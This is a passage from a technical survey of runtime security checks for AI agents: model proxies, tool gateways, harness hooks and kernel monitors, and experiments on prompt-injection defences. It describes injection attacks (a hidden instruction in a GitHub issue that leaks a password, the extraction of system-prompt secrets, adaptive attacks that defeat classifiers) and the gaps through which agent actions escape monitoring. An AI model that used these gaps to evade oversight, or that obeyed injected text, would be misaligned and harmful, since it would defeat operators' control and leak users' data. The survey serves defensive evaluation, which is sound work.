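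Checking small pieces can also miss a key or phrase that is split between two of them. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks for AWS's managed agents. LiteLLM lets a check hold back the last few characters of each piece until the next arrives. AISIX can hold the full reply, up to a default limit of 256 KB, and blocks anything larger. API7 warns that even then, some kinds of streamed data that AISIX doesn't recognise reach the application unscanned.

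Some output checks never block a stream. By default, a custom LiteLLM check that runs after the model's reply examines a streamed reply only once the client has received all of it. Portkey, another gateway, likewise leaves the client to act on the results of output checks on streams. As a result, a user might read something offensive from a chatbot, or an agent's harness might run a tool call, before the check flags it.

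Holding back a tool call adds little delay by comparison, because the harness has to wait for the complete arguments anyway before it can run the tool. The only added delay is the time the check takes.

### The latest message or the whole session

The harness resends the conversation with every call, so a proxy that scans the whole request rescans the old messages each time. If each of 40 calls adds one unit of text, the proxy scans 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 units, compared with 40 if it scans only the new text. A match in an old message can also block every later request in the session.

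AISIX therefore has a setting that limits the input check to messages after the model's last reply. These include the newest tool results, where an indirect injection would first appear. Older messages still go to the model but are not checked again, even if they contain an injection that the first check missed. The setting also makes it harder to recognise an attack spread over several messages.

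LiteLLM's judge scores the latest message in an ordinary chat and uses the earlier ones as context. When an agent's request ends with a tool result, the judge scores all the text instead.

LiteLLM can also leave system messages or tool results out of the check. Leaving out system messages is useful because some applications send long system prompts that a strict injection filter mistakes for an attack. Leaving out tool results is much riskier for an agent that reads web pages or tickets, because outsiders can write the text that then goes unchecked.

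Analysing the logs is another way to find patterns across a session. Ayenson's *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows* describes an early prototype at Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring. The proxy logs each exchange, and a query searches the logs for suspicious sequences, such as more than 50 requests with over ten different prompts in an hour. A coding agent can exceed that threshold during one ordinary task, though it may suit people typing into a chatbot. Limits for agents need to be based on how agents normally behave.

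### Delay

An agent calls the model many times, so small delays add up. If a task makes 40 model calls, and checking each request and each reply takes 50 milliseconds, the checks add 40 × 2 × 0.05 = 4 seconds. At 3 seconds per model call, the task would take two minutes without the checks, so they increase the total by about 3%.

Classmethod's *I tried implementing a dynamic content filter using generative AI*, a developer's blog post, gives a delay of tens of milliseconds for a managed filter and hundreds of milliseconds to seconds for a filter based on a language model. Two checks of 1.7 seconds on each call would add 136 seconds to the same task, more than doubling its length.

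Running the input check alongside the model call can reduce the delay. The proxy sends the request immediately and holds the reply until the check finishes, so the check adds delay only if it takes longer than the model, as Writer explains. In the first example, this would save 2 of the 4 seconds. However, the provider receives the request before the check has finished. A parallel check could therefore stop the agent from acting on a hostile instruction, but it could not keep the AWS key from the provider.

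### When the check itself fails

A check that depends on an outside service will sometimes get no answer. The proxy can then fail open, letting the text through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking it. During an outage, failing closed stops every agent that relies on the service, while failing open leaves them running without the check.

Some products fail open by default and others fail closed, and the defaults change. API7 says AISIX failed open until version 0.11.0 and now fails closed. On LiteLLM, the default depends on the check. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a check that fails closed by default, and LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes one that fails open by default, with a time limit of 30 seconds.

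LiteLLM's judge also fails open, including when the proxy can't parse its verdict. An unparseable verdict is more serious than an ordinary outage because an attacker may be able to cause it. Text that makes the judge output something other than a score would pass, with only a warning in the log. Failing closed is safer for tools that send out or delete data.

### Inside or outside the agent loop

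Where a check runs also determines how much of the conversation it can use. In *Securing AI agents*, Matsuzaki compared two arrangements for Datadog, which sells the checking service AI Guard. A user asked an agent to summarise an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The issue contained hidden instructions to call a second tool, which returned a dummy password, and to include that password in the reply.

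The first agent ran on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service in which AWS runs the agent loop. The customer supplies the code that carries out each tool call, so the check had to go in that code. The code receives the tool's name and arguments but not the conversation, so the check can't be used to determine whether the call suits the user's request. It can still filter what the tool returns, and it detected the dummy password.

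Matsuzaki wrote the second agent's loop himself, which allowed checks at four points: before the first model call, before each tool call, after each tool result, and before the final answer. Given the conversation as context, AI Guard flagged the hidden instruction in the issue, the call to the password tool, that tool's result, and the final answer. It did not flag the user's request or the call that fetched the issue.

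Matsuzaki switched off blocking in both tests so that the attack would run to the end, and he concludes that either arrangement could have stopped it. There was only one attack, written by an employee of the vendor, and only two of the six texts that AI Guard assessed were harmless. The tests show what information is available at each point, but they provide little evidence about detection rates. The six assessments took between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds each and added 10.4 seconds to one short task.

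An LLM proxy receives nearly everything those four checks received. The proposed tool call is in the model's reply, the tool's result is in the next request, and the final answer is another reply. A team that runs its own loop can therefore use a proxy to get much of this context without rewriting the harness. With a managed agent, the calls between the loop and the model stay inside the provider's service, so the customer can't put a proxy between them.

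Traefik's *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026) argues that checks belong outside the agent's process, because an attacker who controls the process can switch off any check inside it. Traefik sells a gateway that runs checks outside the process. The argument is convincing when the attacker has planted a malicious library in the harness. It is weaker for prompt injection, which changes what the model proposes but doesn't by itself change the harness's code. To switch off the checks, an injected agent would need a way to edit its own settings, which a shell may provide. Checks inside the loop are still better for pausing a tool call, so the two placements work well together.

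### What model traffic cannot show

A proxy between the agent and the model handles only the text they exchange, which describes the agent's actions. If the model proposes to run a script called "build.sh", the proxy receives the command and, in the next request, whatever the script printed. If the script also copied files or contacted an outside server without printing anything about it, a judge that reads the whole conversation would find only a successful build.

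AISIX also doesn't scan the model's reasoning as it is generated. If the harness sends readable reasoning back with the next request, an input check on the whole conversation will scan it then, one step late, but a check limited to the latest messages won't. Some providers include an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which AISIX passes on unchanged. Redacting a name from the readable summary therefore leaves it in the encrypted copy that goes back to the provider. Better access to the reasoning would help only partly, because a model can choose an action without writing out its reasons.

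The hardest thing to judge is whether an ordinary-looking action is what the user wanted. Suppose an agent proposes to email a spreadsheet to an outside accountant. If the user asked for this, a judge can find the request in the conversation. If the instruction came from a document, the judge has to decide whether the user meant the agent to follow that document, because people often tell agents to carry out the steps in a file. The user may have arranged this with the accountant by phone, or may never have heard of the accountant, and the text passing through the proxy could be identical in both cases.

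## Which agent actions each checkpoint can see

An LLM proxy can't check what a script does if the script prints nothing about it. Every other checkpoint also misses some actions, but different ones. Toyoda and colleagues mapped these gaps with guardscope, a framework that works out which actions a control can check from a given position and then tests the answer on a running agent. They measured coverage, meaning whether an action passes through a check, but not whether the check then decides correctly.

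### Fifteen routes to an effect

The study lists 15 paths that an action can take from the harness to its effect. Four are calls to tool servers. The harness can call a server over HTTP, or it can call a server program on the same machine through the program's standard input and output or through another local connection. A tool's own code can also call another tool server.

Another four paths run through the harness and the programs it starts. A tool may only compute something in the harness's memory. The harness may also open files and connections itself. It can start a separate program, such as a shell, and that program can keep running in the background after the tool call ends.

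Besides making tool calls, an agent can open a network connection, either directly to an outside server or to a helper program on the same machine that may pass the data on. It can also hand work to a sub-agent, or to a scheduler that runs it later.

The remaining three paths involve no ordinary tool call. Some harnesses, such as the coding assistant Aider, extract edits from the model's reply and apply them. A harness can also send a tool server a request that isn't a tool call, such as a request for a stored document. Finally, a tool server can send a request to the harness.

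Toyoda and colleagues drew up this list from real harnesses, in discussion with two AI models that proposed and criticised candidates, so it may not be complete. It also counts kinds of path, not how often agents use them. A control that covers one path in 15 could still check most of an agent's actions if the agent uses that path for nearly everything.

### Eight placements of a control

Toyoda and colleagues call an action "checked" if its route crosses the point where the control makes decisions. They call it "prevented" if something outside the control's rules, such as a network filter, blocks the route, and "bypassed" if neither happens.

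The comparison covers eight arrangements. The first is an agent with no controls on it. The next three use a tool gateway. The simplest puts the gateway in front of HTTP tool servers, the next also blocks direct network connections, and the fullest also routes local tool servers through the gateway. Three more work inside the harness: the harness's own permission system, that system plus a gateway, and a policy engine in the harness's process. The eighth is a control in the kernel. The three harness arrangements have identical results, so they share a column here.

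| Path | Tool gateway | Gateway, direct network blocked | Same, with local tools routed through it | Checks in the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP tool call | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Local tool call (two paths) | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that works only in memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
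| Separate program | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Tool call made by another tool; request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Edits taken from the model's reply | Bypassed | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
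| Harness's own file and network operations; local helper; background program; request from a tool server | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Scheduled work | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |

"Depends" means that the checkpoint can see the action in some setups but not others, based on how the operator has connected the parts. For example, the harness's checks apply to a sub-agent only if the sub-agent shares the harness's dispatcher (the code that sends out tool calls) or inherits the harness's settings.

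These counts come from analysis. A tool gateway alone checks one path. If direct connections are blocked and local tools are routed through the gateway, it checks three paths and the block prevents another. The harness's own checks cover five. A kernel checkpoint covers 13 unconditionally and misses only the tool that works in memory, because that tool makes no requests to the operating system.

Every placement below the kernel misses the five paths in the last two rows of the table. Adding a gateway to harness checks gives an operator more detail about the same tool calls but doesn't cover those five paths. Toyoda and colleagues make a broader claim, that combining checks adds features but not coverage, but their own table doesn't support it. Harness checks cover separate programs, which a gateway misses, and a network block stops direct connections, which harness checks miss.

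One of the five, the harness's own file operations, is also debatable. The study's example is Claude Code's read, write and edit tools. But *Introducing Prempti* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, describes a hook that intercepts Claude Code's file reads and writes before they run and checks them against Falco rules. The hook can therefore check ordinary file edits in Claude Code without kernel-level monitoring, although it covers only the operation that the agent declares.

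### What the runs measured

To test the table, guardscope feeds a real harness a recorded series of decisions, so no model takes part and every run attempts the same 15 actions. A separate kernel sensor, Tracee, records what happens on the machine, and guardscope compares that record with the control's own log. Before each run, guardscope sends an action that the control must refuse and waits for the refusal to appear in the log. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would look like one that the actions had bypassed.

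The 15 actions use only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, one kind of local tool call, the harness's own operations, and direct network connections. The rest of the table, including every "depends" entry, is based only on analysis. Most runs used a harness called Pi, with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway. Repeating the simplest gateway arrangement with OpenClaw gave the same counts.

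Seven of the fifteen actions were tool calls, and all three arrangements inside the harness checked them. Under these arrangements, the other eight actions, which included file writes, new processes and access to credentials, took effect with no check. The fullest gateway arrangement also checked the seven tool calls, and its network block stopped two of the other eight actions.

The kernel control, ActPlane, also checked seven actions, but none of the same ones. It missed every tool call and a message sent by UDP, which sends data without first opening a connection. It allowed six of the actions it checked and killed the other, a new process.

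Toyoda and colleagues say that their runs confirmed the derived results. This is generous for the kernel, because the table lists tool calls as checked and ActPlane missed all seven. They explain that a kernel control covers an operation only if its makers have attached code, called a hook, at the right place. Thirteen paths is therefore the most that a kernel control could cover, and ActPlane, the only one they tested, covered far fewer. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

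The harness checks and ActPlane missed different actions, so running both would have covered 14 of the 15. Adding a block on direct connections should have stopped the UDP message. The study recommends combining layers this way but did not run the combination.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026), a paper on controls in agent frameworks, gives another reason to add the block. If developers wrap a check around each tool but forget one, that tool's actions go out unchecked and nobody notices. If the operating system also refuses direct connections, the forgotten tool fails with an error, which somebody is likely to investigate.

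### ActPlane

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,116 statements from the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. They classed 64% as rules about what an agent must or must not do. Most of the rules concerned something the computer does, such as running a command or changing a file, but about three-quarters of that group left out a detail that software would need to enforce them. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't name the command that runs the tests.

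ActPlane has an agent read the project and translate each rule into a short formal rule, which the kernel enforces. A rule can notify the agent, block an operation before it happens, or kill the process responsible. When a rule applies, the agent receives a written explanation. To follow events over time, ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network endpoints. If a process reads a file of passwords, it acquires that file's label, and so does anything it later writes or starts. A rule can then forbid anything with that label from connecting to an outside server, however many steps separate it from the password file.

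In one test, Zheng and colleagues took 38 of these rules and generated five sessions for each, three of which broke the rule. The agent broke it directly through a tool call, through a script it had written earlier, or through a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77% of the 114 violations, compared with 34–40% for three checks that work on tool calls. The three checks detected almost none of the violations hidden in harmless-looking files. The design favours a kernel control, because two-thirds of the violations happened below the level of the tool call, but it shows how much an agent can do there. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions that obeyed the rules, compared with 24 to 28 for the checks on tool calls.

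A second test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that could be completed only by doing something unsafe, such as sending out credentials. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without it. An agent wrote the rules after reading each task description, which often contained the harmful request. It would not have seen a harmful instruction that arrived later in a web page when writing the rules.

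Some of the 28 misses were harmful chat messages or file contents, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. Others were uploads and database changes inside a service's own container, where the agent achieved the forbidden result by a route that no hook covered. ActPlane missed guardscope's tool calls for the same general reason. ActPlane slowed the test workloads by 1.9–8.4%.

### Proxies on the model link

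Toyoda and colleagues also sort existing products into their eight arrangements. They group proxies that carry only model traffic with agents that run under no control at all. LiteLLM is not in that group because it can also carry traffic to tool servers.

This grouping follows from all 15 paths starting in the harness, after the model's reply has arrived. A proxy on the model link comes before that point, so no action passes through it, and it can't confirm that an action took place.

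A proxy between the harness and the model can prevent a tool call even if the call itself would not pass through the proxy. The harness gets the call from the model's reply, which does pass through. If the proxy holds the reply back and removes the proposed call, the harness never receives it. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* does this with rules on tool names. For a forbidden call, the proxy either returns an error or rewrites the reply as ordinary text. In the documentation's example, it replaces a proposed call to a weather service with a sentence saying that the model has no access to live weather.

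Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, built a proxy that sits between OpenClaw and its model. It deletes forbidden tool calls from the model's reply and leaves a notice in their place. Over 500 automated tasks, the proxy intercepted 447 tool calls and blocked 26% of them, including all 70 calls to run a command and all eight to start another agent session. Both of those tools were on a fixed list of forbidden tools. The result shows that a proxy between an agent and its model can enforce such a list, but it is little evidence that a proxy can recognise an attack.

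By this reasoning, a model proxy could check proposals on the same five paths as the harness's checks. It would also receive the edits that Aider takes from the model's reply, which are missed by the harness's checks in the table. Toyoda and colleagues tested neither point. On every path, though, the proxy receives only the proposal.

### Breadth and meaning

A kernel control covers the most routes by which an agent can act, but it receives the least information about each action. Suppose an agent reads the file /data/r.txt. A tool gateway receives a request to the "read_file" tool, with the path as its argument. A permission check in the harness receives the same details, plus the point in the conversation where the model made the request. A kernel control receives a record that a process opened the file and of which process started it. The record doesn't include the tool request that led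 to the read.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) points out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker look alike at the level of network connections. Both appear as connections to a numerical address on port 443, usually with encrypted contents.

Even complete information about an operation may not show whether it is harmful, because that can depend on the task. Joos and Pradel give the example of an agent that adds a line to .bashrc, a file of commands that the shell runs whenever it starts. This write is necessary if the user asked the agent to change the shell's settings, but it is a reason for alarm if the user asked for an update to a README.

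Checks on tool calls miss what a program does after the agent starts it. If an agent compiles and runs a malicious program, Prempti receives only the compile and run commands, and CNCF recommends Falco's kernel sensor for monitoring what the program then does. *Kairos* (2026) likewise distinguishes monitors that cover only the actions an agent declares from monitors of a machine's input and output. The latter work whatever interface the agent uses, but only if the agent has no other way out of its isolated environment.

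Joos and Pradel measured how much the missing information weakens a defence. They gave a coding agent a tool that did its advertised job while secretly carrying out an attack. One tool checked that a code change was well formed and then deleted a system file that stores group passwords. The conversation contained only a reasonable call and the expected answer. Drift, a defence that compares each tool call with a plan, stopped none of the 85 attacks of this type. Joos and Pradel's own system, which checks system calls, let six succeed.

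### Joining model traffic to kernel events

AgentSight, the monitor that Zheng and colleagues tried on the README attack, recovers some of the missing meaning by matching model traffic to kernel events in three ways:

- **By process.** AgentSight records which process started which, so it can trace a compiler back to the agent through the shell between them.
- **By time.** It links events to a model reply that came shortly before, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
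- **By content.** It looks for a file name, web address or command from the reply that turns up again in a system call.

AgentSight uses a second language model to read the combined record in the background, so it can report an attack but doesn't block one. It slowed the agent by 2.9% on average across three coding tasks, each run three times.

The combined record also helps diagnose ordinary faults. In another trial, an agent called a search tool with the wrong arguments, received an error, and kept repeating the same call. AgentSight's second model identified the loop and its cause.

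*AgentLoupe* identifies two situations in which these links break. AgentSight follows only the agent and its descendant processes, and it relies on events happening soon after the reply. If an agent writes a script and schedules it to run every hour, the system's scheduler, which isn't a descendant of the agent, starts the script later, perhaps after the agent has exited. AgentSight then can't connect the script to the conversation that produced it.

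AgentLoupe instead labels each prompt and passes the label on to the processes, files and network connections that result from that prompt. In a staged version of the scheduled attack, the script kept its label on disk, and AgentLoupe traced the later network connection back to the original request. It also linked two sessions in which an instruction planted in a file during one affected the other. It slowed three workloads by 4.5% to 8%. The only evidence for its accuracy is these two cases, and nobody has measured how often its labels spread too far or miss a link.

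In any system that uses labels, the labels can spread too far. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks processes and files in a similar way but doesn't read the model traffic. Any process that reads a marked file becomes marked, and when a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked too. The rule is deliberately broad so that short-lived processes can't break the chain. A mark therefore means that the agent may have influenced a process or file, and on a busy machine many processes and files could end up marked. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each prompt and recording a link to the old one.

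### Adding context before the action

These monitors explain an action after it has happened. To stop it, a control needs both the effect and the reason beforehand.

A runtime check can see a command's side effects by running it in a sandbox first. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that were exactly what the user had requested, and that Claude Code's automatic approval mode allowed. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other was a database update that also deleted three tables. The paper's system runs the command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command. The median report was under 1 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record of events.

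AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel's system, pauses each system call before the kernel carries it out. If no rule or earlier decision covers the call, a language model judges whether it is necessary and safe. That model receives the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for it, which the harness has to supply. A network proxy decrypts web requests to add their addresses and contents, which the kernel record lacks.

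Agents make so many system calls that having a model judge each one is difficult. An average coding task in the test required 28,167 decisions, and sending nearly all of them to the model would have taken about 25 hours and cost about $13. Fixed rules settled 97% of the decisions, stored decisions settled almost all the rest, and the model judged about eight. The average task still took 108 seconds instead of 60.

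Most false alarms in the attack tests were refusals to open /etc/passwd, the account list from the README attack. These refusals did little harm, because commands that list files then printed users' numbers instead of their names. Missing context did more harm with .bashrc, where five of 20 attempts to plant malicious code succeeded because the model judging the write received the file's path but not the text to be written.

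## How well runtime checks stop attacks in experiments

Researchers test a runtime check by running the same attacks on an agent with and without the check and comparing the attack success rates. They also need to measure utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes, because an agent whose check blocked every request would resist every attack but complete no tasks.

The results depend heavily on whether the attacks come from a fixed list or from an adaptive attacker.

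### Secrets in a system prompt

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine arrangements of defences against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and one is at the University of Michigan.

In one experiment, researchers put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a chatbot's system prompt and had a second LLM-based system try to extract them through the chat. In each round, this attacker sent ten messages, scored the replies, and used the results to write the next ten. Both systems used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off.

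A program scored each reply, adding 0.30 points for each secret, 0.10 for the chatbot's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt. In the longer tests, each defence ran until a reply scored at least 0.9 or for 500 rounds, whichever came first.

| Defence | Round in which a reply first scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening of incoming messages | 39 |
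| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| Priority levels for system and user text | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Filter on the chatbot's replies | Never |
| All of these defences together | Never |
| All of them except the reply filter | Never (highest score 0.10) |

Most of these defences would have looked adequate in a short test. After 25 rounds, the five that later failed had leaked only fragments or part of the secrets. Scores typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round. With security rules at the start and end of the prompt, 0.4% of attacks in the first 25 rounds leaked something, and the worst reply scored 0.05. By round 277, the leak rate was 3.8% and the worst reply scored 0.95.

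Of the five defences, screening incoming messages failed first, although it combined fixed patterns with a language model as judge, two kinds of check that many LLM proxies offer. Deep and colleagues explain that an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, while a filter on replies only has to look for a short list of known secrets. They ran the reply filter three more times alone and three more times with the other defences, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so the figure may be for each arrangement.

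The result of zero leaks is less impressive than it sounds because the filter blocks replies that contain literal text from the system prompt, and only those replies count as leaks. A working filter would therefore score zero almost by definition. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring can miss reworded or encoded secrets, so nobody knows how many replies contained one. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that exact matching stops exact copies, no matter how the attacker persuaded the model to produce them.

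Their claim that only the reply filter withstood the attacks also needs qualifying. With every other defence on and the filter off, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but no reply scored above 0.10. One complete secret would have scored 0.30, so the other defences together also prevented any of the three secrets from leaking in full, at least verbatim.

The task was also much narrower than protecting an agent. A filter with a list of secrets can't be used to determine whether an agent should delete a file or send a customer's address to a stranger. The attacker typed directly into the chat and received every reply, while someone who plants text in a web page may get less feedback. The study doesn't measure how many harmless replies the filter blocked, and a filter that matches any text from the system prompt could block quite a few.

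Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed the three secrets when run with their default safety settings and no added defence. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within 10 rounds, while Claude took 300. Each model played both attacker and defender, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a less effective attacker.

Deep and colleagues recommend that companies keep sensitive AI systems away from the public until they have verified the systems' defences with tools like Swept AI's. This advice would bring customers to their employer. They also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts altogether, which doesn't require buying anything.

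### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can target more than a password when an agent uses tools. AgentDojo, a widely used test suite, gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and workplace-chat accounts, and places prompt injections in the tool results. It then checks whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's task, or both.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences against fixed and adaptive attacks in AgentDojo. The comparison used the most successful of five fixed attacks and the most successful of six adaptive ones for each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rate averaged 21.7% for these fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

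The averages conceal large differences between defences. These are some of the results on Qwen3-4B:

| Defence | What it does | Highest success, fixed attacks | Highest success, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies each tool result | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | Classifies each tool result | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time and compares its tool calls | 6.0% | 30.0% |
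| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 4.5% | 25.0% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much adaptive attacks weaken the defences. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are expensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40, chosen because the undefended agent was already vulnerable in them. This choice raises the adaptive attacks' success rates whatever the defence does. The highest attack success rate rose by 11 points for the undefended agent, which roughly indicates the size of this effect. It rose by 44 points with PIGuard, so the choice of cases can explain only part of PIGuard's decline.

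PromptGuard and PIGuard are trained classifiers of the kind that an LLM proxy or tool gateway can run. Across all six adaptive attack methods, an average of 33.8% of attacks succeeded with PIGuard and 32.1% with no defence. With 40 cases per method, this difference is too small to be meaningful, but the results show no sign that PIGuard helped. PIGuard did very well against fixed attacks, so a buyer comparing these products on those results would have rated it highly.

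Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same weakness more widely. Their adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% for most.

Fixed patterns also do much better on some attacks than others. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested his own open-source detection tool, prompt-shield, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections that he had not used to design it. Its patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35–45% of the subtler ones. Another detector in the tool, which looks for text similar to known attacks, caught 19 of 20 attacks at first and none of 20 after an attacker took account of how it worked.

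Combining detectors may make evasion harder. In a second small test by Munirathinam, the full set of detectors caught all 20 attacks that had reduced one detector's detection rate from 100% to zero. But those attacks were designed to evade only that detector, so the result doesn't show how well the full set would work against an attacker who had studied all of it.

RETA, a defence proposed by He and colleagues, doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. They train the agent's model to write out, before each tool call, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the call follows from the user's request. A second model generates attacks for this training. It is rewarded for finding new kinds of attack as well as for succeeding, so that the agent learns to resist more than one kind.

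On Qwen3-4B, RETA reduced the average success rate of the adaptive attacks to 2.9%, and the most successful method reached 7.5%, or three cases in 40. With RETA, the agent completed 55.8% of users' tasks under these attacks, close to the 57.5% with no defence but well below the 69.2% with MetaSecAlign. It sometimes rejected tool output containing information it needed for the task. In some of the successful attacks, the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out.

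RETA requires retraining the model, which a customer of a hosted model usually can't do, so it is an alternative to a proxy rather than a feature of one. It also made the agent slower, increasing the average run on office tasks from 4.4 seconds to 11.3.

### The effect of repeated attempts

An attacker who can retry is much more likely to succeed, even without learning anything from failed attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). To keep that chance below 10%, the defence would have to reduce each attempt's chance of success to about 1 in 1,000.

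Real attempts are not independent. Resending blocked text to a deterministic check achieves nothing, so assuming independence is too pessimistic for some defences. The long tests by Deep and colleagues indicate that an attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than calculated.

The calculation also supports David C's advice to keep logs that could reveal failed attempts. If the operator notices the failures and shuts the attacker out after ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 63% to just under 10%. This works only if the operator can recognise the attempts as one campaign, and an attacker can make this harder by spreading them across many accounts or web pages.

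### Attacks found on real websites

Researchers wrote most of the attacks in these tests themselves. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses injections collected from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the paper's authors work for Perplexity, which makes a browser agent. Their collection has 38,675 pairs of pages, of which 32,187 contain an injection from a live website. The pages in each pair differ only in that one contains an injection, so a detector can't succeed by learning that attacks tend to appear on pages about certain topics.

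Agents receive web pages in different forms, which Chen and colleagues call views. The HTML view is the page's source code, Markdown is a simplified text version, and the accessibility tree is a structured description that browsers also provide for screen readers. The researchers had 16 models classify 18,350 test pages in each view. They also trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on other pairs from the collection.

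| Detector | HTML: attacks detected / false positives | Markdown: attacks detected / false positives | Accessibility tree: attacks detected / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21.0% | 97% / 21.2% | 97% / 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% / 4.0% | about 77% / 3.8% | about 77% / 4.8% |

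The detection rates here are calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rates, given that half of the pages contain an attack. The detection rates for Claude Opus 5.5 are approximate because it refused to classify some pages.

BrowseSafe-Guard, a much smaller model, did better overall at detecting attacks than the strong general models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the attacks but also flagged about one harmless page in seven, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged few harmless pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard also costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models.

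The way the researchers built the collection helped all of the detectors somewhat. Perplexity's own classifier had already flagged most of the candidate pages, and the rest matched fixed patterns. Three language models then voted on which pages contained an injection. Attacks that look harmless to classifiers and language models had little chance of entering the collection, so detection rates on live traffic are probably lower. GPT-5.5 was one of the three models that voted, and BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on pages selected by the same procedure.

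The view affects which attacks a model detects, even though all three views contain the full injection. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model, detected 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% in at least one of the three. An operator could catch more attacks by checking several views, but would have to run more checks and handle the false alarms from each.

An agent that works from screenshots needs a check tested on images, because some models were worse at detecting attacks in screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano detected about 90% of attacks in the accessibility tree, with 39% false positives, but only about 25% in screenshots. A version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on screenshots detected about 93%, with 6.1% false positives.

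The collection includes pages in dozens of languages, but Chen and colleagues don't report detection rates by language. About nine in ten pages contain an injection at least partly in English, and in 24.4% of the page-injection pairs, the page and the injection have no language in common. The test set has 314 pages with Spanish injections but only 16 with Arabic ones and four with Hindi ones, so it is too small to show how well detectors work in many of the languages it covers.

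One finding supports using a separate check even if the agent's own model is good at spotting injections. Chen and colleagues had 15 of the models carry out tasks on the attacked pages and, in a separate test, classify the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model identified the injection as an attack in the classification test. The models evidently didn't apply this ability reliably during tasks. However, the researchers counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including a change of tone, as following it, so many of these cases may have been harmless.

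### An adaptive test of a detector

The original injections succeeded on 0.5–4% of tasks across seven agents. Chen and colleagues then had other models revise each failed injection, for up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

In a repeat of the test on one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, BrowseSafe-Guard checked each page first. If it flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked and continued the task.

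| Measure | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injections | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

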